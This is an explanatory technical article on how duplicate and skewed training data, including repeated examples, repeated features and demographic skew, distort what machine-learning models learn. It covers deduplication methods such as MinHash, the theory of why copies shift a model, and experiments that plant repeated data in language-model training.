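# How duplicated and skewed training data produce model behaviour that no one intended

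## Training data, copies and skew: the basic ideas

Duplication and skew are two common faults in the data used to train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Developers collect the examples in bulk, often from the web, and the way they collect them can introduce these faults. Duplication means that the same text, image or piece of information occurs many times, and so influences training more than its content warrants. Skew means that different examples share a tendency, as when most pictures captioned "CEO" show men. Either fault can produce behaviour that the developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may recite a web page word for word, and an image generator may draw nearly every executive as a man.

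### From an example to a trained model

A language model continues text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as taking the text so far and giving a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. A training example is one item the model learns from, usually a whole web page. If the example is just the sentence "The kettle is on the stove", the training program feeds in "The kettle is on the" and reads off the probability that the model gives to "stove".

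The loss turns this probability into a measure of error. Language models use the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that really came next. If the model gives "stove" a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. At 50% it would be 0.69, and at certainty zero. For a whole document, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, write the loss as an average over every position in the text:

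ℓ(x; θ) = (1/|x|) Σ CE(f(x)ᵤ, xᵤ₊₁)

Here x is the document, |x| is its length in tokens, and θ is the model's parameters (its millions or billions of adjustable numbers). The term f(x)ᵤ is the prediction after u tokens, and CE (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm from the kettle example.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter a short distance against its slope. After one step the model might give "stove" 11% instead of 10%, and the loss on the sentence would fall from 2.30 to 2.21. Real training runs average the gradients over a batch of many examples before each step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, gives a batch size of four million tokens for the smaller version of the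 model. If the kettle sentence appears in a batch twice, its gradient enters the average twice. Multiplying the sentence's loss by two would have the same effect, so reweighting an example in this way acts like changing its number of copies.

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Language models are usually trained for one or a few epochs, and the Olmo 3 report gives the size of an epoch as 5.93 trillion tokens. An example's repeat count is the number of times the model is trained on it, which depends on both the number of copies in the data and the number of epochs. If the data contains five copies of the kettle sentence and training lasts two epochs, the sentence has a repeat count of ten.

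Low loss on the training data proves little by itself, because a model could reach it by storing the examples. Developers also measure the average loss on text kept out of training, called the held-out loss, where lower is better. For example, the held-out text might include "The saucepan is on the stove". A model that gives "stove" a high probability after "The saucepan is on the" has learned something about kitchens, while one that does so only after "The kettle is on the" may just have stored a sentence from training. Memorisation is storing an example so closely that the model can reproduce it, and regurgitation is output that copies a training example verbatim or nearly so.

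Copies can spoil the held-out measurement too. If one copy of the kettle sentence is in the training part and another is in the held-out part, a model that has stored the sentence scores well on text that was meant to be new to it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) looked for this overlap in two collections of web text. In C4, a set of about 360 million cleaned web pages, 4.6% of the held-out examples had a near-copy in the training part. In RealNews, a set of news articles, 14.4% did.

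### Kinds of copy, and where they come from

An exact duplicate is identical to another example, character for character or pixel for pixel. Web data contains many such copies because mirror sites and aggregators republish whole pages and crawlers revisit the same pages. Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training sets, has taken repeated snapshots of the web since 2007, and a page that did not change between two visits enters the archive twice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started from twelve years of these snapshots. Removing exact copies reduced their collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

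A near-duplicate is a copy with small changes. Many come from templates. Lee and colleagues show two flight adverts from C4 that differ only in the countries, months, airports and numbers of weekly flights filled in. Others come from news agencies, whose stories run on several sites with a different opening line on each. Licences and automatic bot replies recur for legal or business reasons. C4 also contains one 61-word passage about wedding designs more than 60,000 times. Images have near-duplicates too, such as a product photograph that several online shops have each cropped or recoloured. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images, and found one group of about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another of about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. They trained their models for 32 epochs, so a model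 trained on the full set processed some version of that flag nearly ten million times.

A semantic duplicate, such as a paraphrase or translation, carries the same content in different words. "La bouilloire est sur la cuisinière" is a semantic duplicate of the kettle sentence, although the two share almost no words. Abbas and colleagues also apply the term to cropped and recoloured pictures.

Whether a translation acts as a copy depends on the model. Kazdan and colleagues translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradient of each translation with that of its original. In weak models, the two were often no more alike than the gradients of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they pointed in increasingly similar directions, which means that training on the translation changes the parameters much as a second pass over the original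 would. This comparison covers only the direction of an update, so it does not show how much semantic duplicates harm the finished model. To estimate that harm, the team used exact repeats instead, because they could not train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates.

Training examples can be very similar without being copies. Abbas and colleagues give the example of two photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks. The second photograph adds little to the first. Similarly, a collection of a hundred thousand portraits, each of a different male executive, is heavily skewed even though it contains no duplicates.

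### Repeated examples and repeated features

A feature is a property of an input that a model can use to make its prediction. The phrase "duplicate feature" is confusing because people use it for two situations. One is a repeated example, where the same training example occurs more than once. The other is a repeated feature, where several properties of a single input carry the same information.

If a table of weather records contains Monday's row twice, Monday is a repeated example. Temperature is a repeated feature if every row gives it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though each row occurs only once. The same distinction applies to text, but it is harder to see. A page with the kettle sentence might also have "Kitchen" as its heading and "recipes" in its web address, so that several clues point to "stove".

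Deduplication removes all or most of the extra copies from a dataset. It finds groups of matching rows and keeps one or a few from each, so it would leave the Fahrenheit column in place.

### Dataset bias and demographic bias

Dataset bias is any systematic difference between the training data and either the world or the developers' intended use. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes it in terms of the average loss that training tries to minimise. That average is taken over P̂, the distribution of examples in the dataset, while the real world follows some other distribution P. A difference between the two is selection bias in the statistical sense. The paper also describes a problem that fair sampling alone cannot fix. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a fair sample, but the model will probably still do worse on that group because it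 has too few examples of it. The definition therefore includes the intended use, since data can match the world and still serve some users badly.

Much dataset bias has nothing to do with people. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) lists differences in the kinds of scene a collection over-represents, in cameras, lighting and angles, and in the pictures included as "the rest of the world", which show none of the objects of interest. Such differences can be large enough to identify a dataset. In an experiment reported in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks had to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. They were right 84.7% of the time on pictures they had not trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. The three collections therefore differ systematically, but the experiment cannot show which of them, if any, resembles the world.

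*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes an older test in which Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background out of each picture in several object-recognition datasets. The patch showed no part of the object, so a program that can still name the object from the patch must be using some trace of how the photographer or the camera worked.

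Demographic bias is a skew in a dataset, or the resulting skew in a model's output, that concerns groups of people such as women and men. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes that every dataset carry a standard description of its origin and contents, warns that models can reproduce or amplify the social biases in their data. Suppose 80% of the pictures captioned "CEO" in a dataset show men. When asked for a CEO, a generator that draws men 80% of the time reproduces the skew, while one that draws them 95% of the time shows bias amplification, a skew in the output larger than the matching skew in the data.

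For both faults, a behaviour is unintended when nobody chose it and it follows from how people collected or prepared the data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) notes that preparing data is long and costly work in which unwanted bias can enter by accident. The makers of C4, for example, tried to remove repeated text, but their method missed the wedding passage. Repetition can also be deliberate. The *Olmo 3* team first removed copies from its web data and then repeated documents that it rated highly. The team intended the extra emphasis on those documents, but any regurgitation that followed would still be an accident, though a foreseeable one.

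### How developers find copies

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare every example with every other. For the 440 million images in LAION-440M, that would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so every practical method skips most of them.

Exact duplicates can be removed by hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of digits. Identical texts always give the same string, but changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. A computer can go through the collection once, recording each document's string and dropping any document whose string has already appeared. This step alone cut the Olmo 3 web data from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. However, it misses copies that differ even slightly. In a standard set of news sentences, Lee and colleagues found two copies of a sentence about trips back to Cleveland that differ only by a comma.

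Long passages often recur in otherwise different documents, and developers use a suffix array to find them. Lee and colleagues explain it with the word "banana". Its suffixes are the strings that start at each letter and run to the end. In alphabetical order, with their starting positions, they are a (6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5) and nana (3). Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, and their common opening shows that "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. For a dataset, the computer joins all documents into one string, sorts its suffixes and scans the list once for neighbours with a long common opening. Lee and colleagues set the minimum at 50 tokens. In their set of news sentences, 90% of the examples are shorter than that, so the method misses them even when they are identical.

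MinHash detects near-duplicates, and Penedo and colleagues used it to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web dataset. Their program first breaks each document into 5-grams, the overlapping runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents, called the Jaccard index, is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs that occur in either. "The kettle is on the stove" and "The kettle is on the hob" each have two runs. They share one of the three different runs that occur in total, so s = 1/3.

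Next, the program applies a hash function to every run and keeps only the smallest value in each document. A hash function in effect shuffles the runs at random, so any run from the two documents is equally likely to come out smallest. The two documents get the same minimum exactly when that run is one they share, which happens with probability s. One hash function thus gives a single yes-or-no reading of the similarity. FineWeb uses 112 of them and sorts the 112 minima into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one bucket. The probability follows in four steps:

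- all 8 values in a given bucket agree: s⁸
- that bucket fails to match: 1 − s⁸
- all 14 buckets fail: (1 − s⁸)¹⁴
- at least one bucket matches: 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At s = 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10, so each bucket misses a pair about nine times in ten. All 14 buckets miss it about 23% of the time, so the method catches about 77% of such pairs. Lee and colleagues had used 9,000 hashes in 450 buckets of 20, which takes more computation. The same formula applies, with 20 in place of 8 and 450 in place of 14.

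| Similarity s | Caught with 14 buckets of 8 | Caught with 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

The larger arrangement separates copies from non-copies more sharply but uses about eighty times as many hashes. Penedo and colleagues accepted more uncertainty near the threshold to compute fewer hashes. Neither arrangement catches every copy. With FineWeb's settings, nearly 400,000 of a billion pairs at s = 0.9 would go unmatched, though some of those pairs would still be grouped together through a third document that matches both.

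Deduplication misses templated text more often than the table suggests, because changing one word alters up to five runs. An advert of 100 words has 96 runs. Changing one word in the middle lowers its similarity to the original to 0.90. Changing six words spread through the text, about what a new destination and date might require, lowers it to 0.52, and FineWeb's settings catch a pair with that similarity about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues found many templated pages left after their own MinHash step, including tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for each state, with up to hundreds of thousands of documents in a single group. The step also missed pages that a crawler had revisited after a small update.

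Looser settings would catch more of these but also remove more documents that only look alike. Many teams therefore use MinHash to find candidate pairs and a slower test to confirm them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact hashing, then MinHash, then a count of the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. The company still accepts some wrong removals for speed, and it skips the last check for some very long documents and highly repetitive groups.

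None of these methods would connect the kettle with "la bouilloire". *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, applies the same 14 buckets of 8 within each language separately, so the program never compares a text with its translation. Finding semantic duplicates requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes for texts or pictures so that similar content gets similar lists. Abbas and colleagues embed every item, sort the items into tens of thousands of clusters and compare pairs only within a cluster, which cuts the work on LAION-440M to under 5 × 10¹² comparisons. Pairs count as duplicates if their cosine similarity (1 for lists that point in the same direction) exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.97, half of the images had at least one duplicate. The method also works on video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical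 AI* (2025) reports using it to remove about 30% of the training clips, keeping the highest-resolution copy from each set of duplicates.

The weak point is the similarity threshold. The same score means different things in different embedding models, and texts in a technical field resemble each other because they share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that 37.5% of the pairs in their top band, from 0.99 to 1.00, were false positives, even though matches there look most certain. They changed the rule so that a document was flagged only when several close matches added up, and the false positive rate in that band fell to 28%.

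## What theory says a repeated example or feature does

Extra copies of an example change the average loss that training minimises. A repeated feature does not change that average, but it affects which of several equally good solutions the model reaches.

### How copies change the loss

Suppose a dataset holds N distinct documents and document i occurs kᵢ times. With K = k₁ + … + k_N rows in total, the average loss and its gradient are

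L(θ) = (1/K) Σ kᵢ ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

∇L(θ) = (1/K) Σ kᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

Extra copies of a document add no information, but they multiply its contribution to the total loss and gradient by the number of copies. Suppose a training set has 100 distinct documents, of which 99 occur once and one occurs 101 times. The repeated document accounts for 101 of the 200 copies in the set, so it has 50.5% of the weight, compared with 1% if it occurred once. The combined weight of the other 99 documents falls from 99% to 49.5%.

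The extra weight matters most where the same words are followed by different ones in different documents. Suppose all 100 documents contain the words "The kettle is on the", followed by "stove" in the 99 single documents and "hob" in the repeated one. If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the documents, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The best probability for "hob" is then 50.5%, although the word appears in only one of the 100 documents.

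Although their share of the loss is fixed, copies of a document have most of their influence before the model has learned them, because the gradient also depends on how well the model already predicts the text. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct word is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that word. The size of this slope is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.005 when p is 99.5%. At 99.5%, the slopes from all 101 copies add up to 0.505, about the same as from one unfamiliar document at 50%.

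Taking many small steps on an example differs from taking one large step, because each small step uses a gradient recomputed after the previous one. Programmers usually give an example the weight of h copies by multiplying its gradient by h and taking one step. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) instead gives an exact formula for the result of h successive steps on a linear model with squared loss. Suppose the target is 1, the prediction starts at 0, and each ordinary step removes a tenth of the remaining error. Ten steps bring the prediction to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while one step with a tenfold gradient brings it to 1. With 101 copies, successive steps bring the prediction to 0.99998, while the single multiplied step brings it to 10.1, about ten times the target.

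Copies of an example within one batch multiply its contribution to the gradient, although averaging over a large batch dilutes the effect. Copies in different batches act like successive steps on that example, with steps on other examples in between. A near-duplicate or a translation counts as a copy here only to the extent that its gradient points in the same direction as the original's. Kazdan and colleagues measured this similarity.

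### Why copies differ from new data

A hundred new documents on one subject would also give that subject more weight, but they would do less harm than a hundred copies of one document, because their peculiarities differ and partly cancel out. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) work this out exactly for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data.

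In this set-up, each row of data has p features and a label that is a weighted sum of all of them. The model receives only the first m features, so part of every label depends on features missing from its input. Suppose a model of house prices receives the floor area but not the view. Over many independent houses, the effects of good and bad views roughly cancel. But if one small house with a superb view occurs 100 times, the fitted model associates small floor areas with high prices.

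The training data has n rows that occur once and d rows that occur r times each. Let C_u be a matrix that summarises the observed features of the unique rows (the sum of xxᵀ over those rows), and let C_d be the same for one copy of each repeated row. The fit uses C_u + rC_d, just as it would with extra independent rows. The difference lies in the variance that the hidden part of the labels adds. With independent rows in place of copies, this variance would be proportional to C_u + rC_d. With copies, it is proportional to

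C_u + r²C_d

The square appears because all r copies share the same hidden part. If 100 independent coin tosses each score +1 or −1, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the total has a variance of 100. If one toss is counted 100 times, the total is either +100 or −100, so its variance is 10,000.

Given the observed features, the expected test error is

‖β_out‖² [1 + tr((C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹)]

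The first factor, ‖β_out‖², is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the model never receives the hidden features. The trace (tr), the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, gives the excess error from training on a finite and partly repeated sample. With one observed feature, scaled so that its average square is 1, C_u is about n and C_d about d, and the excess becomes

(n + r²d)/(n + rd)²

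The table applies the formula to 900 unique rows and 100 repeated ones. The repeated rows always total 100, so a higher copy count means fewer distinct rows among them. The last column uses a large-sample approximation of the full formula for a model with 100 observed features.

| Distinct rows in the repeated set (d) | Copies of each (r) | Excess error, 1 feature | Excess error, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
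| 100 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0019 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0109 | 0.133 |

With one feature, the excess rises steadily as the copies concentrate on fewer rows. At r = 100, the 1,000 rows give an estimate no better than 92 independent rows would. Deleting the 99 extra copies would leave 901 distinct rows and reduce the excess almost tenfold, to about 0.0011.

A developer cannot see this in the training error. In the one-feature case, the training error falls by exactly as much as the test error rises, because the fit moves towards the copied row, which makes up a tenth of the data used to measure training error.

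With 100 features, the worst case is an intermediate one, in which several rows are each repeated several times. A single repeated row supplies only one equation, and a model with 100 adjustable weights can satisfy it by moving them along one direction, which leaves 99 directions for the rest of the data. Chudnovsky and colleagues call this limit "memorize-and-isolate". A model with only one weight has no spare direction, so the repeated row shifts its whole fit. Ten rows with ten copies each are harder for the larger model to isolate, because they take up ten directions and are repeated enough to distort the fit but not enough for the model to fit them completely. At the other extreme, 100 rows that occur once each are ordinary data.

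A model with more features can isolate more rows, so the size of the repeated set that does the most harm grows with the size of the model. Chudnovsky and colleagues confirm this in simulations of the regression and report a similar peak in language models. The test-error formula is exact, but their evidence for the peak comes from simulations, not a general proof. The regression has no attention layers or other components specific to language models, so such a peak can arise without them. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism causes the peak in language models.

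### The same information in several features

Deduplication does not remove repeated features, and a small case shows how such a feature affects a model. The derivation is original and unpublished, and it uses only ordinary gradient descent.

Let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature a equals y in every training row and appears in c separate columns. A rival feature b also equals y in every row but appears in only one column. The model multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results:

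f = (u₁ + … + u_c)a + vb

The loss is ½(f − y)², and all weights start at zero. Write S for the sum of all c + 1 weights. Because a and b both equal y during training, the calculation is short:

- the prediction is f = Sy
- the error is f − y = (S − 1)y
- the slope for any one weight is the error times that weight's input, (S − 1)y × y = S − 1
- every weight therefore takes the same step, η(1 − S), where η is the step size

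All the weights start equal and take equal steps, so they stay equal. Training ends when S = 1, at which point each weight is 1/(c + 1). The copied feature's c weights total c/(c + 1), while the rival's single weight is 1/(c + 1).

With c = 9, the copied feature ends with 0.9 of the total weight and the rival with 0.1. On a training row with y = +1, the model correctly predicts 0.9 + 0.1 = +1. If the copied feature reverses its sign when the model is used, while the rival stays correct, the prediction becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. This is strongly wrong, although a fully reliable feature was available throughout training. With a single copy of each feature, the prediction would have been 0.

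Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the data cannot prevent this. One such solution puts the whole weight on the rival and would still predict +1 after the reversal. The training method determines which solution the model reaches. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from zero on an underdetermined squared-loss problem reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ten weights of 0.1 have squares that add up to 0.1, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. Gradient descent therefore spreads the weight over many columns, most of which belong to the copied feature.

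The weather table from the previous section works the same way. If the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns are converted to a common scale and each predicts rain exactly as well as humidity does, temperature gets two thirds of the weight because it has two of the three columns.

### Easily available features

Research on shortcut learning examines the same effect under less artificial conditions. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails in use, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They raise availability partly by amplification, which covers both replicating a feature and increasing its numerical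 range. In the derivation above, c copies have the same effect as multiplying a single column by √c, so an amplification of 64 corresponds to 4,096 copies.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 artificial examples with two features, one of them amplified. When each feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, they relied on it more than the best possible classifier for the same data would, even when it was right only 85% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers.

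The effect also appeared in images. Each test image contained a circle and a square of varying sizes, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In photographs, the background covers many pixels, so its information is repeated across the input. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, networks trained on pictures with smaller or colourless backgrounds were better at classifying waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

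Hermann and colleagues find that linear models have almost no availability bias, while the linear model in the derivation has a large one, because the data differ. In their experiments both features are sometimes wrong, often in different rows. Those rows determine how much weight each feature should get, and a linear model can learn that weighting regardless of the number of copies. In the derivation the features always agree, so no row can correct how the model divides weight between them.

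Even when correcting rows exist, they can take a long time to work. Suppose the copied feature is wrong in 1% of rows and the rival is always right. The best linear solution then puts all the weight on the rival. Its correlation with the copied feature is ρ = 0.98, and gradient descent approaches the solution at two rates, which solve

λ² − (c + 1)λ + c(1 − ρ²) = 0

For c = 9, the rates are about 9.96 and 0.036. The model first reaches roughly the nine-to-one split at the fast rate, then shifts the weight to the rival about 280 times more slowly. A training run that stops early therefore keeps most of the bias.

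Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide linear networks have no availability bias, but they use a narrower measure, which compares the direction of the model's predictions before and after the features are rescaled. In their linear case the two sets of predictions are always multiples of each other, so the measure is always zero. The predictor in the same proof still weights each feature by the square of its amplification. If two features are equally predictive and one has c copies while the other has one, their weights are in the ratio c to 1, as in the derivation. For wide networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the narrower measure does detect a bias, which always favours the more available of two equally predictive features. This result depends on several approximations, including one to the ReLU formula.

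Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label. The measure can also miss one shortcut when the model learns another first. In the paper's Waterbirds tests, the large number of land birds had also become a shortcut, so skew in the class sizes added to skew in the backgrounds.

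### Features that stop others from being learned

In the derivation, the rival feature alone would have reached a weight of 1, but nine columns of the copied feature reduced the error so quickly that the rival stopped at 0.1. Researchers call a similar effect in neural networks gradient starvation. Once a model classifies an example correctly using one feature, the example's loss and gradient are small, which leaves little signal for learning a second feature.

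*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", considers a class in which one feature occurs in every example and another in only some. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Repeated examples can therefore also distort a model by making a feature rarer. Suppose 50 pictures of a class show both features and 50 show only the common one. If each picture that shows only the common feature appears nine times, the class has 500 rows, and the share showing the rarer feature falls from 50% to 10%, even though the data still contain all 100 original pictures.

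Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define the effect in *Gradient Starvation*. Each feature has a strength, which measures how prominent it is in the network's response to the training data. One feature starves another if raising the strength of the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly and the network is trained using cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters.

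Their simplest experiment trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The team then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups. The network trained on these points used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curve.

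The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In the experiment it restored the curved boundary. It could not help in the derivation above, where the output depends only on S, because the penalty would shrink S but leave the nine-to-one split unchanged. When two features always agree, only different data or an intervention on the features themselves can change their shares. Starvation can also be useful, according to the paper, because ignoring weaker features may protect the model from learning noise if the dominant feature remains reliable in use.

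### When extra copies stop mattering

Copying an example increases its weight in the loss but does not always change the final model. In the regression, the model had too few parameters to fit every row, so the copy counts determined where the errors fell. A classifier that can get every training example right has less need to increase the error on one example to reduce it on another.

Soudry and colleagues analyse this case for a linear classifier with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They assume separable data, which means that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss never reaches zero, and larger weights can always reduce it by making the correct answers more confident, so the weights grow without end. Their direction, which determines the boundary between the classes, converges to the maximum-margin solution, where the boundary is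 as far as possible from the nearest examples. The boundary depends on where those examples lie, so adding a second copy of an example does not move it.

A short calculation explains why the copies drop out. Let u be an example's margin, its score in favour of the correct class. Once u is large, the example's pull on the weights is close to e^(−u), so k copies pull with a strength of

k e^(−u) = e^(−(u − ln k))

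k copies of an example act like one example whose margin is smaller by ln k. For 101 copies, the difference is 4.6. It stays fixed while training raises all the margins roughly in line with ln t, where t is the number of steps, so the effect of the copies vanishes in the limit, but very slowly. As a rough guide, 4.6 is a third of ln t after a million steps and a sixth after a trillion.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave this way by reweighting one class, which acts like copying all of its examples. One experiment used 10,000 small pictures of cats and dogs, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, heavier weights made the network assign more pictures to the favoured class. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to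 how the network classified pictures. On a typical test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is loose because the 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which raises agreement.

The same fading occurred with text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind on artificial points and small pictures, and also reports a strong early effect that later fades. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading formally.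 *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that when training ends after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect how well a model generalises, through the margin and the balance between the training data and the target population.

Some common training choices restore part of the effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stops the growth that the argument depends on. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, both preserved some of the class weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

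When Byrd and Lipton deleted many training pictures of one class, the trained network assigned fewer test pictures to that class, and giving the remaining pictures more weight did not restore the balance. Under long training, then, copying a rare group's examples is a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

The effect of repeating a feature does not fade in this way. In the derivation with nine copied columns and one rival, the maximum-margin solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. This is again ten equal weights of 0.1, so the copied feature keeps 90% of the total weight. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the points are, and extra columns move the points, while extra rows put more points in the same place.

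### Why language models are a different case

Language-model training breaks two conditions of the fading result: the data is not separable in the usual sense, and training stops early.

Unlike pictures in image classification, which normally have one label each, the same opening words recur in text with different continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" might follow. No model can give all of these a probability of 100%. The lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and a model reaches it by matching how often each continuation occurs in the data.

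Thrampoulidis proves what gradient descent does when a linear model has enough parameters to approach that floor. If two words both occur after a given context, the difference between their scores settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The scores of words that never occur there keep falling, in a direction determined by a maximum-margin rule. Copies of a document change the frequencies, and so permanently change the differences at which the scores settle. Suppose three documents continue the sentence with "doctor" and one with "lawyer", so the odds are 3 to 1 for "doctor". If the "lawyer" document occurs nine times, the odds become 3 to 1 for "lawyer", and longer training only brings the model closer to them. In the kettle example, "hob" likewise stays at 50.5%. The proof covers only the last layer of a model, with a fixed numerical representation of each context, so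 it only suggests how full language models behave.

Several hundred words into a document, however, the preceding text usually appears only in copies of that document. It therefore has only one continuation in the training data, just as each input in ordinary classification has one label. A model could eventually learn that continuation from a single copy, and the number of copies affects how soon it does.

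Language-model training usually ends before that difference can fade. Most documents appear in training only once or a few times, whereas the difference took more than 100 epochs to fade in BERT. Soudry and colleagues also note that their result is specific to plain gradient descent, and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam lead to other solutions. Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weighting examples fade with Adam too, but only over long training. Many language-model developers also penalise large parameters, which would preserve some of the effect even in a longer run.

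In a single pass over the training data, a document that appears 101 times changes the model 101 times. If each change removes a tenth of the remaining error on that document, 90% of the error is left after one copy and about 0.002% after 101. This calculation assumes that the model forgets nothing between copies. In a real run, training on other documents causes some forgetting, so experiments are needed to find how many copies it takes before a model can recite a document.

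## Training runs with repeats planted on purpose

Some kinds of web page, such as licences, adverts and news stories, are copied more than others, so comparing common pages with rare ones cannot separate the effect of the copies from the effect of the content. Researchers therefore choose documents at random, put a known number of copies into the training data, and compare the resulting model with one trained on unique text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this systematically in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), and later teams have built on their design.

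### A small set repeated many times

Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main series, 90% of the tokens came from documents that occurred once, and the other 10% came from a small random sample that the team repeated. They kept that share fixed and varied the size of the sample, so a sample equal to 1% of the training tokens could occur 10 times, for example, and one equal to 0.01% could occur 1,000 times. The held-out text included none of the repeated documents.

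Repeating about 0.1% of the data 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million parameters. The model's held-out loss rose almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats, even though 90% of its training tokens were still unique. Repeating a larger sample far fewer times, or a smaller one far more times, did much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues express the damage as a loss of effective size. They trained clean models of many sizes, using only unique text, to plot held-out loss against size. A damaged model's effective size is the size at which a clean model would have the same loss. Larger models are damaged at lower repeat counts. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like clean models 0.55 times as large, while a model of a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times as large. With 122 repeats, the damage was greatest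 at around a billion parameters.

To explain the peak, the team suggests that memorising the sample can lower the training loss even if the model gets worse at everything else. In their rough figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10% completely, so that its loss there is zero, and predicts the other 90% only as well as the smaller model would. Its average training loss is then

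0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the trade. Whether the model has to make it depends on the sample. A tiny sample takes up little capacity, and a large sample with few repeats is too much to memorise. In between, memorising the sample uses a large part of the model's capacity. This account fits the result that the damage peaked where the loss on the repeated sample approached zero. But the team did not measure how much capacity memorisation took up, and the regression with duplicated rows has a similar peak.

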